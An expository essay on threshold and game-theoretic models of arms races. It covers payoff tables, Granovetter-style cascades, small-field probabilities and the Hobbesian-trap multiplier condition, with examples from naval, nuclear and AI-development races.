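# Threshold Cascades and Preemptive Escalation in Arms Races with Heterogeneous Participants

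## Why a participant joins a buildup it does not want

An arms race is a competition in which rivals, usually states, add to their weapons or speed up work on a technology at least partly because of what they see their rivals doing or expect them to do. The standard cases are the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied models of arms races to the companies and governments that develop it. Some participants in a race build regardless of what the others do, some build only once most of their rivals have, and a few may never build. The mix can determine whether one participant's buildup stays isolated or leads to a general escalation.

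All the participants in an arms race may build even though most of them would prefer that nobody did. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, argued that the superpowers were in roughly this position, and that each side preferred mutual reductions to every other outcome, wanted above all to avoid disarming while the other armed, and believed that the other would most like to arm alone. The evidence is indirect. Plous asked members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred, and Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, had earlier used survey data from the US Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite. Plous also allowed that for much of the Cold War each side, by its own preferences, had been better off arming whatever the other did.

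The idea that fear alone could drive such a race is older. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack can grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other side fears. In the version that Schelling (1980) included in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either belief gives him a reason to shoot first.

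Arming has a slower version of the same problem, which Jervis (1978) analyzed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but a navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping lanes threatened any country with a coast or colonies, whatever the British intended.

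A participant builds up preemptively when it arms, or speeds up development, because it expects rivals to do so and not because it wants the race. Unlike preventive war, in which a state attacks now to secure or block a future shift in power, a preemptive buildup involves no attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) studies whether states might fight a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. A preemptive buildup also differs from arming for gain, where the aim is the lead itself. Hobbes had already separated quarrels over gain from quarrels over safety, and *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) represents the two motives, greed and fear, as separate numbers. Historians find the motives harder to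 separate. Baliga and Sjöström point out that Russia's long-standing wish to control the Turkish Straits fits either.

### The payoffs of building and holding back

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, describe the decision with three quantities. A participant's own cost of building is c, its loss if it alone holds back is d, and its gain if it alone builds is μ. Two participants choose once, at the same time, whether to build. The table gives the row participant's payoffs.

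| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant builds** | −c | μ − c |
| **Participant holds back** | −d | 0 |

A builder is always at least as strong as its rival, so it never suffers d. If both build, neither gets a lead and each has spent c. By assumption, d is larger than μ, so falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. If μ were larger, a rival's buildup would make one's own less attractive (strategic substitutes).

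Officials reasoned in these terms before game theory existed. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost, a payoff of μ − c. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, a payoff of −d. If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position, a payoff of −c. The memorandum favored building the railway. It left out the fourth cell, in which neither country builds, and Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis.

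The kind of game the participants are in depends on c. If c is above μ and below d for both, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Each participant does best when both hold back, but would rather build than be the only one that hasn't. Joint restraint and joint building are both stable, but joint building is worse for both participants.

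If c is below μ for both participants, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Building is the better choice whatever the rival does, yet each ends with −c when joint restraint would have given 0. If c is above d for both, holding back is better even against a rival that builds, so neither textbook game applies. Nor does either game describe the pair if their values of c fall on different sides of μ or d.

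The table does not let c fall below zero, so it excludes the case where building is worth having for its own sake and two builders are better off than two abstainers. Game theorists call this Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has round-by-round payoffs of this kind, in which each player gets 2 if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. The dilemma returns because unsafe players accumulate a risk of disaster. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, so both are worse off playing unsafely once the risk passes about 13 percent.

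Much of the argument about AI races is about which game the participants are in. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that can each follow a baseline path to AGI or an accelerated one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected reward for accelerating alone exceeds the shared risk that acceleration brings, and a coordination game much like the stag hunt if the risk is larger. In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. This result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country exposes both to the full risk, so the second adds no danger by joining.

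*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, though in its later versions shared catastrophic risk can create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma reading. It argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because advocates may overestimate the benefits and because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

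*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* makes a more general objection, arguing that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states that have no authority above them. One limit of the payoff table is that it makes both participants choose without knowing what the other will do. Jervis noted that a state that can survive being exploited for a while can instead wait, see what the other does, and arm later.

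### The threshold

Most participants have to decide without knowing what a rival will do. Suppose that a participant puts the probability that its rival builds at p. Its expected payoffs are then:

- from building: p(−c) + (1 − p)(μ − c) = (1 − p)μ − c
- from holding back: p(−d) + (1 − p)(0) = −pd

Building is at least as good as holding back when (1 − p)μ − c ≥ −pd, and moving the terms around gives the condition in Baliga and Sjöström:

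c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd

So a participant builds if its cost is no higher than an average of the gain and the loss, weighted by how likely each is. To solve for p, write the right-hand side as μ + p(d − μ), subtract μ from both sides, and divide by d − μ, which is positive because d is larger than μ:

p ≥ t, where t = (c − μ)/(d − μ)

The participant's threshold, t, is the smallest probability of a rival building at which the participant prefers to build. In a race with many participants, p can stand for the share of rivals that build if the loss from holding back grows in proportion to that share and the gain from building shrinks in proportion to it. The two-player model does not establish these conditions, so applying the formula to a larger group requires assuming them.

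Three invented participants show the range. All have d = 10 and μ = 2, and they differ only in cost.

| Cost c | Threshold t | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.06 | Builds even if no rival does |
| 6 | 0.5 | Builds if p is 0.5 or more |
| 12 | 1.25 | Holds back even if every rival builds |

The first participant is an unconditional builder, which some papers call an instigator or a dominant strategy type. The third is a holdout. The second participant's choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to others building. At p = 0.5, building and holding back are both worth −5. At p = 0.6, building gives −5.2 and holding back gives −6, so it builds. At p = 0.4, building gives −4.8 and holding back gives −4, so it holds back.

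When the middle participant knows it is facing the unconditional builder, it builds and ends with −6, although it would have been content with 0. The unconditional builder loses 1.5 and does not get the lead it wanted. It would have preferred joint restraint, but it cannot be trusted to hold back, because it would gain 0.5 by building alone.

In these terms, the superpowers that Plous describes both had thresholds between 0 and 1, but each mistook the other for an unconditional builder. This mistake is easy to make because seeing a participant build shows only that its threshold was no higher than its estimate of p, whether it built out of fear or aggression.

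Schelling's first formal model contains the same kind of switch. Its two players have the same payoffs: 1 each if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack. Each player also has a known probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake. With these payoffs, the critical probability is 0.5. If the probability is 0.2 for both players, both choose restraint. If it is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, both choose to attack, the 0.2 player out of fear and the 0.8 player because it foresees that fear. Schelling was looking for a process in which fear gradually increases the danger, but in this model the danger either stays at its initial level or becomes certain. When every participant switches abruptly in this way, a buildup can spread gradually only if participants switch at different points.

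### What makes thresholds differ

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, participants differ in their cost of arming, c, while d and μ are the same for everyone. If c falls from 6 to 4 for the middle participant above, its threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Money is only part of c, and outsiders can observe little of what determines it. A country that can get expertise and fissile material from the former Soviet Union pays less for a nuclear weapon than one that cannot, and a leader who badly wants to spend on relieving poverty gives up more by arming. Prestige, or the gratitude of an important constituency, lowers c.

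Fear of falling behind affects the threshold through d. Raising d from 10 to 18, with c back at 6, again lowers the threshold to 0.25. Jervis writes that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely wait until an aggressor on the Continent had made its intentions clear, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would by then have been in grave danger. People in the same government can also disagree about d. American opponents of a crash program for the hydrogen bomb thought the country's margin of safety would survive a Soviet lead, while the program's advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

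When the appetite for a lead, μ, is 4, the middle participant's threshold is about 0.33. The value of a lead depends on what its holder can do with it. Jervis argues that this may be little, because extra arms may win no territory, or win territory that is expensive to garrison and hard to absorb. For AGI, Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards, access to new markets and military advantage among the possible rewards, all of which a company and a government would value differently.

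The participant's estimate of the danger in the technology itself affects c to the extent that its own buildup adds to that danger. If the middle participant believes that building carries an extra expected harm of 3, its cost rises to 9 and its threshold to 0.875. At an extra harm of 5, it becomes a holdout. But a large enough d can outweigh this estimate. With c at 9 and d at 30, the threshold falls to 0.25. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of this combination, in which officials tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable.

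The threshold is separate from the estimate p, and participants can differ in both. Jervis finds both differences between Britain and France after the First World War. France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did, so its p was higher. In the first years after the war it was also more willing to give up other things for security, so its threshold was lower. France therefore kept the larger army and moved quickly against German assertiveness. Jervis thought that in the 1920s this may have increased the hostility France feared. He also thought that a country with low security requirements, like Britain at the time, risks having too few arms and trying to conciliate an aggressor.

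## How differing thresholds produce a cascade, and which distributions stop it

When participants have different thresholds, one buildup can set off a chain of others. One participant builds regardless of what the others do, its buildup is enough to bring in a second, those two bring in a third, and so on until there are too few builders to bring in anyone else. The distribution of thresholds determines where the chain stops, and the standard method for finding that point comes from sociology. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, set out to predict how many people would join a riot, a strike or a migration if each of them waited for enough others to go first. The model is general rather than specific to weapons, and it applies to an arms race only to the extent that states or companies can see who has started building.

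Granovetter's threshold plays the same role as t, but it is the proportion of the group that a person has to see join before joining, not a probability. Working with thresholds instead of payoffs lets the model handle many participants who all differ, which Granovetter thought game theory did badly. However, thresholds omit the size of the payoffs, so their distribution can show how many participants will build but not how much they lose as a result. Multiplying a participant's c, d and μ by ten leaves its threshold the same but makes its loss from a race in which everyone builds ten times as large.

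### One builder brings in the next

G(p) is the fraction of participants whose threshold is p or lower. Write r(t) for the share of participants that have built by round t, where t counts rounds and is not a threshold. If 60 percent have built by round 2, the builders in round 3 will be everyone whose threshold is 60 percent or lower. The same holds in every round, so

r(t + 1) = G(r(t))

If r(0) = 0, the first round adds the unconditional builders, G(0). In the basic model, nobody who has joined drops out, so r never falls, and the process ends when G(r) = r.

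Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each value. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks the window, but nobody joins in, because the two people with threshold 2 are both waiting for a second rioter. The average threshold has only risen from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter thought newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

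A single participant can determine whether an arms buildup spreads or stays isolated. People who explain an arms race from its outcome can therefore wrongly conclude that most participants were aggressive because the buildup spread, or that the others were peaceful because it didn't.

### The diagonal test

A graph shows where the process ends without working through each round. The horizontal axis is the share already building, the vertical axis is G, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. Where G lies above the diagonal, more participants are willing to build than are already building, so the share grows. It stops growing where G first crosses the diagonal from above. G may cross the diagonal again at a higher share, even at 100 percent, but a process that starts from zero will not get that far.

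A crossing from above is stable because G is flatter than the diagonal there. Suppose its slope is 0.5 and an accident leads an extra 4 percent of participants to build. About 2 percent more follow, then 1 percent, then half a percent, and the total addition levels off at about 8 percent. In general, the total is the initial addition divided by (1 − slope), so at a slope of 0.9 the same accident would add about 40 percent, if G stayed that steep over that whole range.

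Where G crosses the diagonal from below, it is steeper than the diagonal, so each wave of joiners is larger than the one before and the crossing is unstable. If the share of builders is slightly below the crossing, too few participants are willing to build for that share to last, and if it is slightly above, the buildup continues to the next stable crossing. The unstable crossing is therefore the share of participants who would have to build for some other reason before the rest followed.

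Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, worked out what happens when one adds unconditional builders to a large population whose other thresholds cluster around one half. If s is the share of unconditional builders, their distribution is G(p) = s + (1 − s)(3p² − 2p³), and their solution gives these end points:

| Unconditional builders | Stable crossing where the cascade stops | Unstable crossing |
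|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 44% |
| 10% | 17% | 33% |
| 11.1% (one ninth) | 25% | 25% |
| 12% | 100% | none |

As s grows, the two crossings move toward each other. They meet when s is one ninth, and above that the cascade reaches everyone. Someone who watched s rise from 5 to 10 percent would see a fairly modest response and might well conclude that this population was hard to provoke.

### How the spread and shape of thresholds matter

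An even spread of thresholds from 0 to 99 is a special case, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution. He kept the mean threshold at 25 in a group of 100 and changed only the standard deviation, which measures how far thresholds spread around the mean. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of joiners rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. As the standard deviation increases further, the number of joiners declines slowly toward 50.

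When thresholds are close together, G crosses the diagonal three times: from above at a low level, then from below, then from above again near 100. As the spread widens, more people have very low thresholds, which raises the low end of the curve and moves the two lower crossings closer together. At a spread of 12.2 they merge and disappear, leaving only the crossing near 100. With a very wide spread, almost half the thresholds lie below 0 and almost half above 100, so the group consists mostly of unconditional builders and holdouts in equal numbers, and about 50 join.

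The average participant is equally willing to join on either side of the jump. Granovetter could explain the jump mathematically but admitted that he had no sociological account of why such a small change should matter so much. In an arms race, a wider range of attitudes can therefore be enough to set off a general buildup. If one government becomes more hawkish and another more dovish by the same amount, the hawkish one may start a chain that the dovish one cannot interrupt because its threshold is too high.

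The jump can also take many rounds to develop. For a very large group with mean 25 and standard deviation 12.5, just past the critical value, the formula gives 2 percent building after the first round, 5 percent after the fifth, 8 percent after the tenth and 14 percent after the fifteenth. Four rounds later, almost everyone has joined. G is only just above the diagonal in the low range, so each round adds very little until the curve steepens. During those first fifteen rounds, an observer would have trouble telling this process from one that is about to stop.

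*A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) points out that bell-shaped threshold distributions usually lead to either nobody or everybody acting, which seldom happens, and that users of the model often don't explain where the distribution comes from. In the paper's simulations, people respond to their neighbors in a network, and these interactions produce a broader distribution of thresholds.

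Yin (1998), in *Equilibria of Collective Action in Different Distributions of Protest Thresholds*, compared normal, skewed and bimodal distributions to understand why protests sometimes turn into revolutions that surprise even their participants. A skewed distribution has most of its thresholds toward one end, and a bimodal one has two separate clusters.

The simplest skewed case is G(p) = p², in which three quarters of the thresholds are above one half. By Ishikawa and Fontanari's equations, if unconditional builders make up 20 percent of such a population, the total number of builders reaches only 25 percent. If they make up 40 percent, it reaches 67 percent, and everyone joins only once they make up half. Each additional unconditional builder raises the total by more than the last, but the total never jumps. If the skew runs the other way, as in G(p) = √p, half of the thresholds are below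 one quarter. If 1 percent build at first, 10 percent build in the next round, 32 percent in the one after, and eventually everyone does.

A cascade can stop partway when participants' thresholds form two clusters. Suppose that 40 percent of participants have thresholds spread between 0 and 0.3, with a few unconditional builders among them, while the other 60 percent all have a threshold of 0.7. The cascade spreads through the low cluster and stops at 40 percent. The majority's restraint withstands small disturbances, but if another 30 percent of participants built for some other reason, the rest would all follow at once.

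True holdouts limit a cascade more firmly. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, an earlier paper with the same title, studied polarized populations in which many people have thresholds close to 0 and many others close to 1. The holdouts prevent full participation however the process starts, and participation settles at a stable intermediate level.

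### Why average attitudes do not predict the outcome

Three of these distributions have an average threshold of one half. If thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 in a group of 100, everyone builds. If they cluster around the middle and 5 percent of the population is added as unconditional builders, 6 percent build. If they are split symmetrically between the two ends, as in the polarized case, about half build.

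A group with a lower average threshold can even build less. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, imagine a group in which every member has a threshold of one, so each would act as soon as anyone else did. Nobody acts, because no one will act first. In a group with thresholds from 0 to 99, every member joins, even though the average threshold is much higher.

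The average threshold is a poor predictor of a cascade because each stage depends only on whether some remaining participant's threshold is low enough to be met by the number already building. Participants with much higher thresholds have no effect yet, and those with much lower ones have already joined. A survey showing that governments have on average become more afraid of falling behind is therefore weak evidence about whether a race will start. Predicting that requires knowing which governments would move first and which would follow.

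Inferring attitudes from the outcome is also unreliable. Granovetter cites interviews by the sociologist David Matza with delinquent boys, most of whom thought stealing cars was wrong and did not particularly want to do it. Each went along because he would have lost status by refusing once the others had joined. An observer who saw only the thefts would have thought the boys were eager to steal.

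One early test suggests how much a forecaster would need to know about individuals. Granovetter reports that David Dozier (1977) had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate thresholds from the women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary regression when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds. Above one half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were close to fully accurate. However, some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices, which weakens the result. Nobody has records of two dozen comparable races between states or AI companies from which to estimate thresholds in a similar way.

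### Fields of five to ten participants

Even a forecaster who knew the distribution of thresholds in a population could be wrong about a particular group drawn from it. Granovetter imagined a large city where exactly 1 percent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random. If a crowd had exactly the city's distribution, everyone in it would riot. But a random crowd has a 0.37 chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of containing nobody with threshold 0, in which case nobody riots. It has a 0.14 chance of containing exactly one person with threshold 0 and nobody with threshold 1, in which case only one person riots. So about half of all crowds end with at most one rioter.

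A naval race or a race among AI developers may have only five to ten serious participants. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) gives (n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹/nⁿ as the chance that n random thresholds, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, form an unbroken chain. If a field has one unconditional builder and n other participants with such thresholds, each responding to the share of its rivals that are building, the chance that nobody follows the unconditional builder is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

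| Field | Chance that everyone builds | Chance that nobody follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unconditional builder and 4 others | 49% | 32% |
| 1 unconditional builder and 9 others | 26% | 35% |
| 1 unconditional builder and 99 others | 3% | 37% |

A small group of participants is more likely to escalate completely because fewer thresholds have to be met in turn, but its outcome is also hard to predict. Five participants drawn from the same population of possible governments would end in a general race about half the time and in an isolated buildup about a third of the time. In the remaining cases, the cascade would stop somewhere in between.

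These chances depend on whether participants measure their thresholds against the whole group or only their rivals. Fontanari uses the whole group, including the participant who is deciding, and finds that the chance that everyone joins is 1 divided by the size of the group, or 20 percent for five participants and 10 percent for ten. When four out of five participants have built, the fifth sees all of its rivals building but only 80 percent of the group. With a threshold of 0.9, it would join if it counted only rivals but hold out if it counted the whole group. The difference is trivial in a group of 100. With the whole-group count, Ishikawa and Fontanari's solution for evenly spread thresholds implies that the chance that everyone joins equals the share of unconditional builders at the start. Three unconditional builders in a group of ten would raise that chance from 10 to 30 percent.

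When the thresholds are known, a counting rule from Macy and Evtushenko replaces the probabilities. For the cascade to reach everyone, more than L participants must have a threshold of L or lower, for every number L from zero to one less than the size of the group. Otherwise, the cascade stops at the smallest L for which this fails. A hypothetical group of eight states, with thresholds given as numbers of rivals, illustrates the rule.

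| Change to the field | Thresholds | Builders at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 8 |
| One state goes from 1 to 3 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 2 |
| One state goes from 4 to 7 | 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7 | 5 |
| One state goes from 3 to 4 | 0, 1, 1, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7 | 8 |

When one of the states with threshold 1 becomes more patient, only two states have a threshold of 2 or lower. Two builders are not enough to bring in a third, so a change in one state makes six hold back. The state whose threshold rises from 3 to 4 makes no difference, because enough others are ready to build at that stage. So in a small field a single participant can stop a cascade, but only if no other participant can fill its place in the order. It need not be the most reluctant of the eight. The most reluctant state, with threshold 7, does nothing to slow the race in the original field.

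A gap in thresholds that stops one cascade may not stop the next. Granovetter regarded thresholds as specific to a situation, so every new crisis or weapon can produce a different set. If each occasion had an independent 10 percent chance of a full cascade, the chance of avoiding one across ten occasions would be 35 percent. He used this calculation to suggest that larger cities may have had more riots simply because they had more incidents that could grow into one.

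### When participants act at random

All of these calculations assume that participants act exactly at their thresholds, but people are less reliable than that. Macy and Evtushenko found that this unreliability makes cascades in large groups easier to predict. In their simulations, people far above or below their thresholds almost always behave as expected, but people near their thresholds may join too early or fail to join, and those who have joined can drop out. The average error rate is 3 percent.

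In one simulation, 100 groups of 100 people had thresholds drawn from Granovetter's normal distribution at its critical point, with mean 25 and standard deviation 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the cascade failed in the rest. When people occasionally made errors, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds. A few people who join too early are enough to bridge a gap in the distribution, after which the cascade sustains itself. Errors therefore make the outcome easier to predict, because every group ends at full participation, which in an arms race would be a general buildup.

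In groups of ten, errors reduced the variation in outcomes only a little. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation was 21 percentage points with errors and 27 without. Small groups have larger gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might fill them by accident. Arms races also have few rounds. If each round is an annual budget, 100 rounds take a century. With five to ten participants, their exact thresholds probably matter more than the averaging effect of random errors.

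In the same simulations, some groups had too few instigators to start a cascade when everyone acted exactly at the threshold. Random errors sometimes supplied the missing instigators, which Macy and Evtushenko call spontaneous instigation, and the whole group mobilized. Errors in the other direction never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded. An accidental buildup might be more dangerous than an accidental riot, because a person who joins a riot by mistake can go home, while a state that has paid for a fleet will usually keep it.

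### When some rivals count for more

The basic model gives every participant the same influence on every other. Granovetter relaxed this assumption in an example about a person whose threshold is 50 percent, in a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting. With equal influence, the person stays out. But if friends count twice as much as strangers, and 15 of the person's 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, the rioters have a total weight of 15 × 2 + 33 = 63 and everyone else has a total weight of 5 × 2 + 47 = 57. The rioters' weighted share is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so the person joins.

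Fear can lead a participant to give some rivals more weight than others, just as friendship can. A participant with seven rivals might give the technological leader four times the weight of any other, so that the weights add up to ten. If only the leader builds, the participant responds as though 40 percent of its rivals were building, although the true share is 14 percent. If the other six build and the leader doesn't, it responds as though the share were 60 percent instead of 86. With a threshold of 0.35, the participant builds if the leader does, even if no other rival has, while with a threshold of 0.7 it holds back as long as the leader does, even if the other six all build.

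If most participants watch the same leader, a threshold distribution that looks safe when everyone is counted equally may be unsafe. The leader's restraint would also have more influence than another participant's. But unequal influence does not always make escalation more likely. In simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, Granovetter found that adding friendships usually stopped the cascade, reducing the most common outcome from 100 rioters to one. In the crowd missing the person with threshold 1, friendships sometimes restarted the riot, but it rarely grew beyond five to ten people.

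Participants may also be unable to see some of their rivals. The basic model assumes that everyone responds to everyone else, which suits a crowd in a square better than events scattered over a wide area. Granovetter mentions a study of the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles that counted more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. Mainly regional rivalries between states may likewise produce several small cascades, linked only by states with rivals in two regions.

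### Fixed thresholds, simple choices and visible rivals

The model holds each threshold fixed while the cascade runs. Granovetter claimed only that thresholds often stay the same long enough for the process to finish, and noted that the arrival of police could change the risks of rioting partway through. He also warned against mistaking a change in behavior for a change in threshold. A government that promises restraint for ten years and then builds may have had the same threshold all along, and built because more of its rivals had. But a riot lasts hours or days, while an arms race can last decades. In that time, governments change, early builders may make the technology cheaper for later ones, and a frightening demonstration can raise d for everyone. G will therefore move in a long race, and a stable crossing may disappear before the cascade reaches it.

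A threshold also describes a yes-or-no decision, while a state chooses how many ships to build and an AI developer chooses how much to spend. The model is a fair approximation for buildups with clear steps, such as testing a first nuclear weapon. A larger buildup could be treated as a series of such steps, each with its own thresholds. But the model does not describe a participant that answers every addition with a slightly smaller one, because that participant never switches from no to yes.

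Even a yes-or-no choice fits the threshold model only if the participant switches once as more of the others join in. Granovetter's example of someone who switches twice is a diner who avoids both an empty restaurant and one so crowded that the wait is unbearable. Similarly, a state might build when half of its rivals do and give up when nearly all of them have, because it can no longer hope to keep up. With such participants, the share of states building can rise and fall indefinitely.

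The assumption most at odds with arms races is that participants can see who has joined. Granovetter thought the model would be unchanged if everyone overestimated or underestimated the number of joiners by the same amount. But when people conceal that they have joined, others stay out because they don't know their thresholds have been passed. Secret weapons programs could delay a cascade in this way, and exposing them could set off several steps at once.

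Intentions are harder to observe than programs. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and Prairie Fires*, notes that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall in 1979, and that his fall surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against him. Most of the discontent was hidden until people began to act on it. Governments have at least as much reason as protesters to hide how close they are to building. A fleet or a weapons program takes years to complete, so a government that waits to see what its rivals have built may be too late. It has to act on what it expects them to build, and a cascade can begin in those expectations.

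## How fear of a hidden aggressor can start a cascade before anyone builds

When governments cannot see what their rivals are building, a cascade can begin in their reasoning before any of them builds. Each knows that some governments would build regardless, that others would build because they fear the first group, and that its rival is reasoning about it in the same way. Baliga and Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that this reasoning alone can lead two participants into a race, even when both would prefer that neither build.

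Baliga and Sjöström get their result by adding hidden costs to the two-player game described earlier. Each player knows its own cost but not its rival's. The two costs are independent draws from a distribution F that both players know, where F(c) is the chance that a cost is c or lower. Costs range from zero to a maximum, assumed to be below d, so the model has no holdouts. Unconditional builders, whose costs are below μ, are rare if μ is small, so the two players are then very probably in a stag hunt.

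Jervis suggested that such races happen partly because the participants do not understand the spiral they are in. Two rational players who both knew they were in a stag hunt should be able to settle on joint restraint. Baliga and Sjöström's players are fully rational and can still end up in a race, because neither can rule out that the other is an unconditional builder.

### The chain of reasoning

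A player whose cost is just above μ would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too. But the rival might be an unconditional builder, and a player this close to indifference will build if there is even a small chance of that. A player with a slightly higher cost faces the chance that its rival is either an unconditional builder or a player who builds out of fear of one, and this combined chance is enough to make it build as well. The same argument applies to players with still higher costs.

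Baliga and Sjöström compare this to a bank run. A depositor who doesn't need her money may withdraw it because another depositor might urgently need cash, and because the other depositors are reasoning the same way about her.

Suppose, as an invented example, that d = 1, μ = 0.05, and costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.8. A player that puts the chance of its rival building at p will build if its own cost is at most μ + p(d − μ), which here is 0.05 + 0.95p. Unconditional builders make up 0.05/0.8, or 6.25 percent, of possible rivals. Setting p = 0.0625 raises the cost limit to 0.109, and 13.7 percent of possible rivals have costs at or below that. Using 13.7 percent as the new p gives the next row of the table, and so on.

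| Step | Highest cost at which a player builds | Chance that a rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 45% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 7 | 0.62 | 78% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.80 (everyone) | 100% |

A government with a cost of 0.3 has a threshold of (0.3 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.26. It does not build at the first step, where the chance of facing an unconditional builder is 6 percent, or at the next two, where the chances are 14 and 22 percent. At the fourth step the chance is 33 percent, so it builds. Believing that its rival may be afraid of an aggressor is enough to make it build, even if it does not believe the rival is one.

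In 88 percent of pairs in this example, neither player is an unconditional builder, but both build anyway. If μ falls to 0.01, unconditional builders make up 1.25 percent of possible rivals, and about 97.5 percent of pairs contain none. The chain has more steps, but everyone still builds. Both players could hold back only if μ were exactly zero.

Baliga and Sjöström later called this situation the Hobbesian trap, after a similar argument in Hobbes. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) quotes his claim that people must suspect one another even "though the wicked were fewer than the righteous", because they cannot tell the two apart. Like Schelling, they apply the reasoning there to a decision to attack.

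### The multiplier condition

Whether the chain reaches everyone depends on F. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is

F(c)d ≥ c, for every cost c from zero to the top cost

A player with cost c who expects every possible rival with a lower cost to build faces an expected loss of F(c)d from being left behind, where F(c) is the chance of meeting such a rival. The condition requires this loss to be at least as large as the cost of building for every value of c. The gain from building alone, μ, does not appear in the condition, but it leads the first players to build and gives everyone else a small extra reason to do so.

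Each player has a rule that specifies the costs at which it builds. A pair of rules is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing its own rule. By Theorem 1, if the multiplier condition holds, then for any μ above zero the only equilibrium is the one in which every player builds, whatever its cost. If the condition fails, then for small enough μ there is also an equilibrium in which some players hold back.

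The proof of the first part is by contradiction. Suppose the condition holds but there is an equilibrium in which one player sometimes holds back. Its rival must sometimes hold back too, because a player that was certain to face a builder would always build. Each player therefore has a cutoff below the top cost. It builds if its cost is lower than the cutoff, holds back if its cost is higher, and is indifferent at the cutoff itself. Call the cutoffs c₁ and c₂, with c₁ no higher than c₂. Player 1's indifference means that

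c₁ = (1 − F(c₂))μ + F(c₂)d

Player 2 has the higher cutoff and so builds at least as often as player 1, which means that F(c₂) is at least F(c₁). Because d is larger than μ, replacing F(c₂) with F(c₁) cannot increase the right-hand side. So

c₁ ≥ (1 − F(c₁))μ + F(c₁)d > F(c₁)d

This violates the multiplier condition at c₁, so no such equilibrium can exist.

For the second part, suppose that the condition fails at some cost. If μ is small enough, a player with that cost prefers to hold back when it expects only rivals with lower costs to build. A player with the top cost who expects all rivals with lower costs to build expects everyone to build, and so prefers to build. By continuity, a player with some cost between these two is indifferent. If both players use that cost as their cutoff, neither has a reason to change.

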